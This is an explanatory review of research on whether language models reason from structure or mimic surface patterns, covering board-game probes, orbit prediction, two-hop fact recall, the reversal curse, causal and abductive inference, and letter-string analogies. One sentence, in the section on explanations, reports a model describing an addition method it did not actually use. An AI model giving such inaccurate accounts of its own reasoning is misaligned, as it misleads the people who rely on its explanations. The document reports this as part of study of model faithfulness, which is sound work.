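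For each small dataset, the researchers assigned 0 or 1 to every state at random and trained a copy of the model on 100 examples. They then calculated two scores. The first is high when the model gives the same answer for different sequences that lead to the same state, and the second is high when it gives different answers for sequences that lead to different states. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both scores are necessary because a model that always answers 1 would get a perfect first score but fail the second.

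In Othello, the transformer's top predicted move was legal 99.9% of the time, but its two scores were only 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer of the same design that had not first been trained on games scored 0.71 and 0.84 after training on the same small datasets, so by this measure, learning to predict moves had not helped.

One reason may be that different boards can allow the same next moves. The transformer's second score was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones, so it was more likely to confuse boards that allowed the same moves. When the researchers trained models to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often had some tiles wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. We would expect this from training that rewards only the right next move.

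However, another result in the same paper suggests that the model had learned a good deal about the board. Vafa and colleagues trained the models to identify which colour had more tiles. The transformer that had learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the one that started from random weights. Knowing only which moves are legal would hardly explain this gap. The low probe scores therefore show only that the model does not readily use the board when it has 100 examples of an arbitrary new rule, not that it has no representation of the board.

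### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit model had failed partly because of its training set-up. They first suspected the 7,000 bins. A token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, starts out random, so the embeddings of neighbouring bins are at first no more alike than those of distant ones, and training has to put them in order. When Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to predict each bin's coordinate from its embedding in the original model, the R² was about 0.86. The model had a rough map of space, but a circular orbit appeared in it as four blurred clouds. Without accurate distances, it would be hard to calculate a force that depends on distance.

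The 0.86 cannot be the whole explanation. The model predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999, so it must have handled them precisely somewhere, perhaps in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Liu and colleagues allow for this possibility, but they also show that a good linear map is easy to get with other settings. In experiments with simple waves, they found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

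where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins makes the unexplained part about 2.5 times as large, and doubling the data makes it about 2.2 times smaller.

An alternative is to give the model the coordinates as plain numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up when a model continues an orbit from its own predictions, until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Their second change was to add small random errors to the earlier positions during training, so that the model learned to predict from inaccurate positions. With the right amount of this noise, plain numbers gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data they tried.

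This model still did not work in Newton's way, and the third change concerned how far back it could look. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

r_{t+1} ≈ 2r_t − r_{t−1} + a_t(Δt)²

Here r_t is the planet's position at step t, and a_t is its acceleration, which gravity determines. Without gravity the planet would repeat its previous movement and arrive at 2r_t − r_{t−1}. The final term adds the pull of the star. A model that can compute gravity from position therefore needs only the last two positions to predict the next one. Liu and colleagues compared a transformer that could use two positions with one that could use 100, and trained linear probes to read various quantities from their activations.

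| Positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The quantities for the ellipse were the lengths of its two half-axes and a vector giving its direction and elongation. The change was gradual between 2 and 100 positions. The model with the long window also predicted orbits more accurately. Liu and colleagues say this is because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Someone who chose between the two models by how accurately they predicted orbits would have picked the one that represents forces less well.

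Liu and colleagues used only probes and did not test whether the predictions depend on these quantities. A high R² for the force may also follow almost automatically from good predictions. By the equation above, the acceleration is proportional to r_{t+1} − 2r_t + r_{t−1}, so a linear probe could calculate it from any activations that contain the three positions. They also did not train the short-window model on new force problems, which would have been the natural way to answer Vafa and colleagues.

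Their data were also easier to predict because all their orbits had a star of the same mass, while the stars in the original experiment ranged from half the sun's mass to five times that. Two positions show how fast a planet is moving, but working out whether the star is heavy or light takes a third, which shows how fast that motion is changing. A model given only two positions at a time could not predict the original orbits, whatever it had learned about gravity.

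The axes of an ellipse belong to a correct theory of planetary motion, so if the long-window model's predictions depend on them, the model is using structure rather than mimicking. But it is the wrong structure for many other problems. A spacecraft that fires its engine does not stay on one ellipse, and neither do two large planets that pull on each other, but Newton's law applies to both cases. Anyone asking whether a model relies on structure or on surface statistics therefore has to name the variables it should have and the new problems those variables should help it solve. Accurate predictions of ordinary orbits don't show which variables a model uses, because the axes of the ellipse and the variables in Newton's law both produce them.

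### Two-step facts learned late in training

Chains of facts leave less room for dispute about which variable a model should have. To work out when Barack Obama's wife was born, one has to identify Michelle Obama and then recall that she was born in 1964. Researchers call the person in the middle the bridge entity. A model that has only seen "Barack Obama's wife" near "1964" could give the same answer without identifying her.

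Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied how a small transformer learns to make this inference without writing out the step in between. They invented 2,000 entities with 20 random facts each and set apart 5% of the resulting 40,000 facts. They trained the model on all 40,000 individual facts and on many two-step facts, all of them combining facts from the other 95%.

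After about 14,000 training steps, the model had fitted over 99% of its training data but had never got more than 9.2% of new two-step questions right. Its accuracy on these questions kept rising and became almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps. Such improvement long after a model has fitted its training data is called grokking. A researcher who had stopped at 14,000 steps would have concluded that the model had only memorized. On questions that combined two of the set-apart facts, however, the model did not improve even after 2 million steps.

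Wang and colleagues then swapped activations between inputs to see which ones affected the answer. In the fully trained model, the lower layers retrieve the first fact, making the bridge entity available by layer 5 of 8. The upper layers combine it with the second relation to find the answer. Before the late improvement, the bridge entity could already be read from layer 5 but had very little effect on the answer. A probe alone would therefore have found the right variable in a model that hardly used it.

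The researchers explain the change by how much a network has to store. In their main experiment, the training data contained roughly 274,000 two-step facts, or 7.2 for every single fact in the 95%. To memorize everything, a network has to store these as well as the 40,000 single facts. To work in two steps, it has to store at most 80,000 facts, because it needs no more than one copy of the single facts in the lower layers and another in the upper layers. Training penalizes large weights and so gradually favours the solution that stores fewer facts. If this explanation is right, a higher proportion of two-step facts should speed up the change, and it did. With 18 two-step facts for every single fact, the model reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting its training data.

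*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) disputes part of this account. It reports that a model follows the same reasoning path on familiar facts before and after the late improvement, and it describes that improvement as the gradual fitting of memorized facts into a structure the model already had. That study used transformers whose layers share their weights, so each account could be correct for the networks it is based on.

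### Why the second step fails

The two copies also explain why the model could not use the facts set apart. These facts appeared in training only on their own, so training did not lead the model to store them in the upper layers, where it looks up the second step. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation on a different task, in which the model had to compare two entities, for example by age. For this task, the model can look up both facts at the same time in the lower layers, so it needs no second copy. The model again learned late, but this time it also succeeded with facts that had appeared only on their own.

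If this is right, only the second fact should cause errors. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by setting facts apart in the first step, the second step or both. The model eventually learned to answer questions in which only the first fact had been set apart, but never those in which the second had been.

They also replaced the activations that represented a bridge entity in one question with activations for the same entity from an unrelated fact. Early in training, this usually ruined the answer, so the model's representation of an entity still depended on the fact it came from. The model began to answer correctly after the swap at about the same time as it began to answer new questions. By the end of training, it had something like a single variable for each entity, and its answers depended on that variable.

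Zhang and colleagues then built a network that passes its activations through the same four layers twice. These layers look up both the first fact and the second, so each fact needs to be stored only once. This network generalized to all four kinds of question. An ordinary transformer that fails may therefore have learned the rule for combining facts, but apply it in layers that have no access to one of them.

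### Questions without shortcuts

It is harder to tell whether a large language model uses the bridge entity, because researchers don't control its training data. Suppose we ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year LeBron James was born. The bridge entity is 1984, and the answer is the United States, which hosted the games in Los Angeles that year. A model that skips the year and names the country it associates with James will also be right. The same shortcut fails for Prince Harry, who was also born in 1984, because it gives Britain.

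*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, concludes that models frequently use shortcuts of this kind. It cites work that found neurons directly linking the first and last entities of a chain. A model can also use a shortcut and the two steps together, as the Dallas example showed, so finding one does not rule out the other. The survey reports a similar problem in arithmetic, where some models treated operations as if their order didn't matter. These models did well on problems in a fixed format but badly when the statements came in random order.

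The safest way to remove shortcuts is to use invented facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned existing models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on made-up facts. Without writing out the step in between, the models could not combine two made-up facts, but they could sometimes combine a made-up fact with a real one. Their training text could not have linked the made-up fact to the real one, so the models must have combined them themselves.

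The experiments on small transformers suggest a reason for the difference. Real facts appear many times in a model's original training data, often as part of a longer chain, whereas the made-up facts appeared only on their own. The model may therefore have stored a second copy of the real facts where it can use them for the second step. This would explain the results if the second step relied on the real facts, but nobody has shown that large models store facts this way.

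Some recent models fail even when the prompt contains all the facts they need. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026) describes 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, each trained from scratch on one or two trillion tokens of ordinary text. The prompt gives the birth years of three people, then says that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them. The model has to give the birth year of someone in the second group, and guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. No model reliably did better. The transformers with 8 billion weights reached about 50% when the prompt contained nothing else, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when it also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

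This did not show up in other tests. A standard transformer with 8 billion weights scored 60.6% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, where guessing gives 25%. Allen-Zhu recommends including examples of reasoning from the prompt early in training, because such skills can be hard to teach later.

These models are much smaller than the strongest current ones, and Allen-Zhu tested them before any further training, such as the kind that teaches many commercial models to write out their steps. Writing out the steps makes a large difference here, because once a model has written "Michelle Obama", her name enters the first layer like any other token, and the lower layers can look up her year of birth as a single fact. The written step does the same job as the second pass in the network that Zhang and colleagues built, so a model that can't combine two facts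 without writing anything down may do so easily when it can write out the steps.

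## Whether models can infer backwards, from outcomes to causes

The experiments on two-step facts showed that a model can store a fact and still be unable to use it where a question requires it. Something similar happens when a question reverses the order of the sentence that taught the fact. Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported this failure, the reversal curse, in 2023. One of their invented facts was that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey through Time". A model trained on that sentence can complete "Daphne Barrington is the director of", but usually can't name the director when given only the title.

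### Why word order matters

Next-token training makes this failure likely. In the sentence about Barrington, her name comes before the title, so training raises the probability of the title given her name. It raises the probability of her name only given the words before it, so the sentence doesn't train the model to produce "Daphne Barrington" from the title.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier proof by Hanlin Zhu and colleagues that the reversal curse occurs in a simplified one-layer transformer. Training on "A is B" strengthens the weight that leads from A to B but not the one from B to A. The forward answer becomes almost certain, while the reverse answer stays no more likely than a random guess.

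The reversal curse affects facts stored in a model's weights. When the prompt states the fact, strong models can often reverse it, presumably because both names are in the prompt and an attention head can find one and copy the other.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) examines whether the reversal curse arises because models don't grasp inverse relations, such as "parent of" and "child of". In its controlled experiments, accuracy in the two directions was nearly identical when the training data contained both orders. The paper attributes the curse to left-to-right training, not to a failure to understand inverses. Similarly, most people find it hard to recite the alphabet backwards even though they understand "before" and "after". If the paper is right, the reversal curse is weaker evidence for the pattern-matching view than it first appears.

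### Masked training and two entries for one fact

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared next-token training with two methods that let a model use words on both sides of a gap. In masked language modelling, the training program hides some words and the model fills them in, so from "___ is the director of 'A Journey through Time'" the model must produce Barrington's name. The other method keeps a left-to-right model but gives it the sentence twice, first with a gap and then complete, so the model has already read "A Journey through Time" when it predicts the name.

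In each dataset, the models saw many facts in both directions, from which they could learn that the relations are reversible. They saw the test facts only in the forward direction and then had to answer the reverse question. The table gives their accuracy. The source is the entity that comes first in the forward sentence, in this case Barrington.

| Dataset | Next-token training | Masked language modelling | Left-to-right with a masked copy | Source never hidden |
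|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial facts about 1,000 entities | near 0% | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The next-token results on the nonsense words and celebrities come from Gemma 3 4B, which Google released in 2025, so the curse also affects models newer than those of 2023. The two masking methods are harder to compare on those datasets because masked language modelling used BERT-Large, an older model with 340 million weights. The gap between 86.4% and 45.0% may therefore reflect the model as well as the method.

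The most informative result is in the last column, where the models were still trained to fill gaps using the words on both sides, but the gap never fell on the source. Accuracy dropped to 0% on all three datasets, so seeing words on both sides is not enough, and the model has to be trained to produce the source.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked for signs that the successful models stored a fact once and used it in both directions. They recorded activations in the feed-forward layers at the point where the model produces its answer and measured how similar the activations were for a fact and its reverse, averaging over 20 facts. The activations remained very different under both methods.

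The activations for a fact and its reverse might be far apart but still related in a regular way, such as by a constant difference. To check, the researchers subtracted the activations for each reverse fact from those for the forward fact, did the same for other pairs of facts, and trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds of difference apart. For models trained with a masked copy, the probe could not distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. For models trained with masked language modelling, it mostly confused reversals with pairs of facts about the same source. The researchers conclude that the models probably store each direction separately.

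They point out that a linear probe would miss a regular connection that was not linear. The choice of activations also favours their conclusion. The forward question is answered with the title and the reverse question with the name, so the activations that produce these answers would probably differ even if both drew on one stored fact. An intervention would be a better test. If a researcher edited the model to say that Barrington directed a different film, and its answer to the reverse question also changed without training on that question, the two directions would have to share something.

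### A remedy that changes only the data

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept ordinary next-token training but added sentences that contain no new facts. They made up 100 married couples and fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights. For a couple such as Alice and Bob, they trained the model on three sentences: the name of Alice's husband is Bob, the wife of Alice's husband is Alice, and the name of Bob is Bob. The first sentence, the only informative one, appeared six times as often as the other two. Given a husband, the model then named his wife correctly about 50% of the time, compared with about 0% when it was trained only on sentences of the first kind.

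Ma and colleagues present this as a way to break the reversal curse without training on reversed facts. But Alice's name is the answer in "the wife of Alice's husband is Alice", so the method meets the condition Coda-Forno and colleagues found necessary. The model still has to connect "Alice's husband" with "Bob", and no training sentence about a wife makes that connection.

Ma and colleagues prove why such sentences can help a transformer with one layer. This network stores its associations in a single matrix. Among the matrices that fit the training data, gradient descent tends towards one with a small nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. This sum is low when a few shared patterns can account for all the entries.

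A simplified case with one couple and no relation words shows the effect. The matrix columns stand for the network's input name and the rows for its output name, with Alice first and Bob second. The forward fact, from Alice to Bob, puts a 1 in the lower left. The reverse association, from Bob to Alice, is x in the upper right.

| Training data | First row | Second row | Nuclear norm for x from 0 to 1 | Lowest when |
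|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward fact only | 0, x | 1, 0 | 1 + x | x = 0 |
| Forward fact and identities | 1, x | 1, 1 | √(4 + (1 − x)²) | x = 1 |

With the forward fact alone, the optimal solution has no reverse association. The identity sentences add the two 1s on the diagonal, which makes it optimal to set the missing entry, x, to 1 as well. The two columns are then equal, so "Alice" and "Bob" have the same effect inside the network, and it must use the word "husband" or "wife" to determine which name to output. In this small case, the identity sentences work as a remedy through a shared representation of the couple.

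That doesn't establish that the model with 1 billion weights has one, because Ma and colleagues measured only its answers. Some of those answers suggest a fragile link. Accuracy was nearly 100% when people were named by one-token numbers, but about 10% when they had three-token names such as "Catalina". We would expect name length to matter much less if the model had a single representation of each couple. The model also tended to learn a shortcut, copying the name after "wife of", so it answered that Bob's wife was Bob. It did this almost every time early in training, then about 10% of the time, and then slowly more often again.

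### One association for two word orders

Masked diffusion models write text by filling in hidden words in any order, and they suffer much less from the reversal curse. The usual explanation is that they learn to fill gaps using the text on both sides. Jeon and colleagues consider this incomplete, because training on "___ is B" teaches a model to supply A before B, whereas the reverse question, "B is ___", requires it to supply A after B. Some other mechanism must let the model apply what it learned in one position to the other.

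In their analysis of a model with one layer, the word B at position j adds

α_ij × Y_AB

to the score of A for a gap at position i. Y_AB measures how strongly B supports A and doesn't depend on where the words stand. α_ij is the attention that the gap pays to B, which does depend on position. Suppose that the attention is 0.8 in the trained order and 0.5 in the reverse order. If training raises Y_AB from 1 to 5, the contribution of B rises from 0.8 to 4 in the trained order and from 0.5 to 2.5 in the other, although the model never practised the second.

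Jeon and colleagues tested this on pairs of letters, always with the lowercase letter before its capital. In sequences of ten characters, a diffusion model with one layer recovered the lowercase letter 99% of the time in the trained order and 43% in the reverse order. A comparable next-token model scored 0% in reverse. They then changed how the diffusion model encodes position. Consistent with the theory, reverse accuracy fell to 11.5% with a method that makes the stored association depend on position, and rose to 99.8% with one that keeps the association independent of position and changes attention only by a fixed amount for each distance.

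They also fine-tuned LLaDA, a large diffusion model, on facts about parents and children, each stated in one order. The probability of the correct reverse answer rose steadily but stayed below that of the forward answer. This result also fits the account, though it doesn't show that LLaDA relies on a shared weight like Y_AB.

A shared association is compatible with the separate entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues describe, because the two papers compare different questions. Jeon and colleagues change only the word order, and the clue is B and the answer is A in both of their questions. Coda-Forno and colleagues compare recalling B from A with recalling A from B. In the one-layer network, recalling A from B depends on Y_AB, while recalling B from A depends on Y_BA. So a model can use one entry for both word orders and still need a separate entry for each direction of recall. This would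 also explain why accuracy fell to 0% when the source was never hidden, because nothing had then trained Y_AB.

Y_AB is also only an association between two words. The diffusion model passed the test on letter pairs, which involve no relation that a model could understand or reverse. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not explain how models learn inverse relations or when they reverse too much. For example, a model that reversed every sentence by association would turn "Alice is taller than Bob" into "Bob is taller than Alice". A mimic could therefore pass a test of reversed recall. Failing the test would not rule out understanding either, because a model that grasps the relation could fail if it had never practised producing the name.

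### Two causes of one alarm

Experiments on inferring causes from effects usually describe the causes in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall them. Suppose a smoke alarm always sounds when the toast burns or the sensor is faulty, and never otherwise. Each cause is present on 10% of mornings, independently of the other. The alarm then sounds on 1 − 0.9² = 19% of mornings, and when it does, the probability of a faulty sensor is 0.1 / 0.19, or about 0.53. If we then see burnt toast, the probability of a faulty sensor falls back to 0.1, because the toast is enough to account for the alarm. This drop is called explaining away.

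If nobody knows whether the alarm has sounded, learning that the toast burnt should leave the probability of a faulty sensor at 0.1, because the two causes are independent. People explain away too little, and they also treat independent causes as if they tended to occur together.

*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) reports that most of the language models tested avoid both errors. People score about 0.1 on its measure of explaining away, and most models score much higher. Asking models to write out their steps strengthened explaining away in many of them. Most models also treated the two causes as independent, while a minority linked them as people do.

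But a model can explain away too much, for example by putting the probability of a faulty sensor at 0 once it is told about the burnt toast. Dettki and colleagues, who found strong explaining away in GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, also compared the answers of four language models and of people with those of fitted probability models that follow the rules of causal inference exactly. The correlations ranged from 0.56 to 0.88 for the language models and were about 0.77 for people, so some models came closer to the rules than people did and others were further from them. But correlation ignores scale, and would be just as high if every change in a model's answers were half the right size.

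Both sets of results involve two causes of one effect, and a model might have learned from its training text that confirming one cause makes the other less likely. Changing how the causes combine would test this. If the alarm sounds only when the toast burns and the sensor is also faulty, an alarm proves that both are true, so seeing burnt toast shouldn't make a faulty sensor less likely. A model that lowered its probability of a faulty sensor here would be following the usual pattern instead of the stated rule.

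### Choosing an explanation

The prompt in the alarm problem names the causes and gives their probabilities, but most tests of abduction do neither. In *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of more than 60 papers, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) divide these tests into those where a model selects an explanation from a list and those where it has to generate one. They also compared eleven models themselves.

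ART, a widely used selection test, gives two observations and two hypotheses about what happened in between. In one question, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The better explanation is that his phone rang during a performance, not that he jumped up in front of everyone. The table compares the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with average human scores on ART and three other selection tests.

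| Selection test | People | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| ART: what happened between two events | 91.4% | 87.2% |
| e-CARE: everyday causes and effects | 92.0% | 88.0% |
| True Detective: long mystery stories | 47.0% | 42.9% |
| MuSR: murder mysteries | 92.1% | 60.8% |

Newer models have beaten some of the scores in this table. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 27 datasets. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the correct answer on 94% of a sample of 50 ART questions. The best model score on True Detective was 73.3%, well above the human average but below the best human solvers, who exceed 80%.

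A high score on ART may require little comparison of hypotheses. The same study included Jev, a commercial system that picks an option without writing any text. It scored 86.7% on ART, about as well as GPT-5.4 in the survey, but only 36.0% on True Detective, where the clues are spread through a long story. This suggests that the longer cases require an additional ability, which could be weighing hypotheses or just keeping track of more text.

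*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026), a small study of logical form, shows how a model can choose hypotheses without taking account of a rule's direction. It used problems such as "All things that were in the bag are white. These balls are white." The hypothesis that the balls were in the bag would explain their colour. If the rule is instead that all white things were in the bag, it follows that the balls were in the bag, but this does not explain why they are white. The correct answer is then that neither the hypothesis nor its opposite is a good explanation.

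The study covers only GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 3 models, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Without worked examples, GPT-4 answered 42% of these problems correctly, compared with 72% of the matching deductive problems. It usually chose the right hypothesis when one of the two was right, but it never answered "neither", which was correct in half the problems.

In each of those cases, one of the hypotheses followed from the rule by deduction. GPT-4 may therefore have looked for a statement that fitted the rule and the observation, without distinguishing what explains the observation from what follows from it. The request for the most plausible hypothesis may also have misled it. Abe and colleagues did not give the problems to people, who might well make the same mistake. With eight worked examples, the larger Llama 3 model recognized 63% of the "neither" cases, but GPT-4 improved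 to only about 3%. All four models also tended to do worse when the rule contradicted common beliefs, such as a rule that everything made in a sweet shop is spicy.

### How long people and models take

If models compared hypotheses as people do, both might take longer on the same questions. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tested this with 160 ART questions. Each of 120 people answered 40 of them as quickly as they could while remaining accurate. Seven models trained to write out their steps answered all 160, and Arthur compared the number of tokens the models wrote on each question with people's average reaction time.

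Longer questions take longer to read, so the analysis controlled for length. The remaining correlations between token counts and reaction times ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. GPT-OSS-120B's token counts therefore account for about 30% of the variation in reaction times that length leaves unexplained. DeepSeek-V3, which had no special training in writing out steps, had a correlation of 0.20. DeepSeek-R1 had a correlation of 0.33, but the difference between the two was small enough to be due to chance.

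People and models also found the same questions difficult. People chose the right hypothesis on 82.5% of the questions that R1 got right and 47.8% of those it got wrong. Arthur argues that models that had memorized ART would have made hardly any mistakes. He also argues that the effort is unlikely to come from recognizing hard forms of problem, as it could with syllogisms, because the form of an ART question doesn't reveal its difficulty.

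Ambiguous questions could also explain the shared difficulty. With two options, 47.8% is about what people would score by guessing, so some of these questions may have had no clear answer. Such questions would slow people down, lengthen a model's text and lead both to give answers marked wrong, even if they reached those answers in quite different ways. Critics of similar work have objected that correlations like these do not establish a shared mechanism, and Arthur does not claim one. He also notes that the models may have seen ART in training, and that his experiment tested only choosing between hypotheses, not coming up with them.

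### Proposing an explanation

*AbductionBench* reports that models average 84.5% on ART when they choose between two explanations, but 38.2% when they have to write one. On e-CARE, the average falls from 82.8% to 47.5%. Guessing accounts for part of the difference. A system that knew the answers to 69% of the ART questions and guessed the rest would score 84.5%. Allowing for guessing, the drop on ART is therefore closer to 31 points than 46.

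The scoring probably accounts for much of the rest. Another language model judged each written explanation by comparing it with a reference answer, but in abduction the evidence usually allows several good explanations. For example, if a model suggested that Alec tripped over a prop, that would explain why the performers had to make it seem like part of the act, but it wouldn't match the reference answer, which was a ringing phone.

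*Wiring the 'Why'* instead asked a judge which of two explanations was better. GPT-5.4's explanations beat the human reference in 71.3% of comparisons on ART, but measures of similarity to the reference's wording ranked GPT-4o first. A low score for generation can therefore mean that a model's explanations are poor, or that they are good but didn't occur to the person who wrote the reference.

Medical diagnosis avoids some of this ambiguity because each case has one correct disease. On DDXPlus, a collection of simulated patients, GPT-5.4 included the correct disease in its top three in 98.7% of cases when it ranked diagnoses from a list, but in 63.0% when it had to name them itself. This is better evidence that proposing hypotheses is harder than choosing among them, at least in diagnosis. It also fits the worry about "the best of a bad lot", since a doctor can't count on being given a list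 that includes the right disease.

Writing out intermediate steps had mixed effects on generation in *AbductionBench*. It raised one small Qwen model's score from 13.3% to 68.0% on a task that requires linking several premises, but lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's from 76.7% to 64.7% on a task about proposing scientific mechanisms. Within a dataset, longer chains were also associated with lower accuracy. Models may write more when a problem is harder, so this doesn't show that length causes errors.

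### New evidence and further questions

In the earlier example of two friends who go jogging, new information removed the support for a natural explanation. *AbductionBench* includes a test of whether models respond to evidence that arrives in stages. The model must identify the group behind a series of cyberattacks. It receives 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six turns and names one group after each turn.

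In 78.5% of 400 cases, the models named the same group every time. They changed a wrong first answer to a right last one in only seven cases, and a right first answer to a wrong last one in two. The reported accuracies imply that the first answer was wrong in about 326 cases, so the additional evidence corrected about 2% of them. Gemini 3.8 Flash improved from 40% to 44% and GPT-5.6 Luna from 24% to 30%, while the other six models did not improve.

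The researchers conclude that models become anchored to the explanation they form from the first evidence. They may be right, but a model that has learned little about a particular group of attackers can't name that group however much evidence it receives. The models could also see their earlier answers, which may have made them more likely to repeat those answers. The researchers turned off the models' thinking modes or set them as low as possible, so the results don't show how the same models would perform with more thinking. A clearer test would include evidence that rules out the first hypothesis and leaves one familiar alternative.

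In other tasks the model chooses which questions to ask or tests to run, as a doctor does with a patient. Another language model judged whether each question or test was relevant to the correct answer. The share judged relevant fell during the conversation for every model, from 52% to 25% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 37% to 18% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Conversations that began with a relevant question were more likely to end with the right answer.

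Part of the decline arises because the longest conversations tend to be the difficult ones. The judge also compared each question with the correct answer, so it may have marked down questions that would rule out a plausible alternative. For example, a doctor who suspects appendicitis has good reason to ask about kidney stones, even if the patient turns out to have appendicitis.

The final answers are a more direct measure. On the interactive version of DDXPlus, where models had to question a simulated patient before choosing a diagnosis, the best of the eight models scored 44%. GPT-5.4 had ranked the correct disease first in about 80% of cases when it received the evidence at the outset. The comparison involves different models, and a simple text search supplied the patients' answers, which may not always have fitted the questions. Even so, a good score with all the evidence in the prompt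 is clearly a poor guide to how well a model will gather evidence for itself.

### Explanations that an answer depends on

An explanation may be plausible, and even correct, without having influenced the model's answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the addition method taught in school when it had used a different one. *AbductionBench* therefore treats the steps a model writes as part of its output rather than as a record of how it reached the answer.

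The steps also reveal little about whether an answer is right, since a model can write like a careful investigator and still reach the wrong conclusion. For three models, the researchers scored how far the written reasoning moved from evidence to hypothesis, as good abduction should. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.70 for correct answers and 0.69 for incorrect ones. The share of the evidence mentioned in the steps differed somewhat more, at 0.72 for correct answers and 0.61 for incorrect ones.

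A tester can check whether an answer depends on the stated reason by changing that reason. If a model blames a faulty sensor for the alarm because the toast isn't burnt, the tester can change only that detail in the prompt, so that the toast is burnt. If either cause alone is enough to set off the alarm, the probability of a faulty sensor should then fall from 1 to 0.1. If the model's answer stays the same, the state of the toast probably didn't influence it, even though the model gave that as its reason.

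Researchers could make the same change inside the model with an interchange intervention. *Wiring the 'Why'*, which surveys work up to February 2026, found little research of this kind on abduction. Its open questions include which attention heads generate hypotheses, which evaluate them, and how models represent competing hypotheses. The evidence that models infer causes therefore comes almost entirely from their answers. For the ABA and ABB patterns, researchers have also changed the variable inside the model and seen the answer change to match.

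## Whether models draw analogies from shared relations

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised letter-string puzzles to study how people make analogies. In one, "abc" changes to "abd", and the solver has to change "lmn" in the same way. Solving them requires almost no knowledge of the world, only simple relations such as which letter follows which.

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave letter-string puzzles to GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates. The puzzles used six kinds of change, such as moving to the next letter, removing a repeated letter or putting letters in order. Harder versions also altered the second string, for example by doubling every letter. GPT-3 did better than the average student on most kinds of problem, and the researchers concluded that it had developed the ability to reason by analogy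 without training on the task.

Others soon challenged this conclusion. OpenAI has since replaced all the models in the dispute, so their scores are now only of historical interest. But the two sides also disagreed about what a test of analogy should require, and that question applies to any model.

### The same puzzle in a shuffled alphabet

GPT-3's training text contained the alphabet many times over, and some web pages discuss letter-string puzzles. Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, therefore tested GPT-3 with a shuffled alphabet, which they included in the prompt:

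xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

The table shows one problem in each alphabet, with the answers that different rules would give.

| | Normal alphabet | Shuffled alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Example | a b c d → a b c e | b f z t → b f z n |
| Question | i j k l → ? | p d i c → ? |
| Next letter in the stated order | i j k m | p d i s |
| Next letter in the usual order | i j k m | p d i d |
| Last letter copied from the example | i j k e | p d i n |

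The shuffled alphabet distinguishes a solver that recites the usual order from one that applies "next" to whatever order the prompt states. In the normal alphabet, both give the same answer.

Hodel and West combined the shuffled alphabet with a second change, in which the letters moved by two places instead of one. GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10% on four of the six kinds of problem, while 121 students remained about as accurate as before. On the other two kinds, removing a repeated letter and sorting the string, GPT-3 did roughly as well as on the original problems. Hodel and West point out that both use only letters already in the string. Removing a repeated letter also depends only on which letters are the same, as the ABA and ABB patterns do. GPT-3 may have been able to apply sameness, but not succession, in a new setting.

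Webb had predicted that people would also find the changed problems much harder, and the students' results count against this. But Hodel and West do not think a comparison with people can show whether a model reasons. They note that adults would do better than children on these puzzles, and nobody would conclude that children cannot draw analogies. They used the students only to check that the changed problems were fair, which seems appropriate.

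Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the alphabet more gradually. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the letters with other symbols, and tested 263 people and GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the simplest problems, averaged across all alphabets, people were right 75% of the time, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People's accuracy changed little between alphabets, but the models did worse on altered ones, especially those made of symbols.

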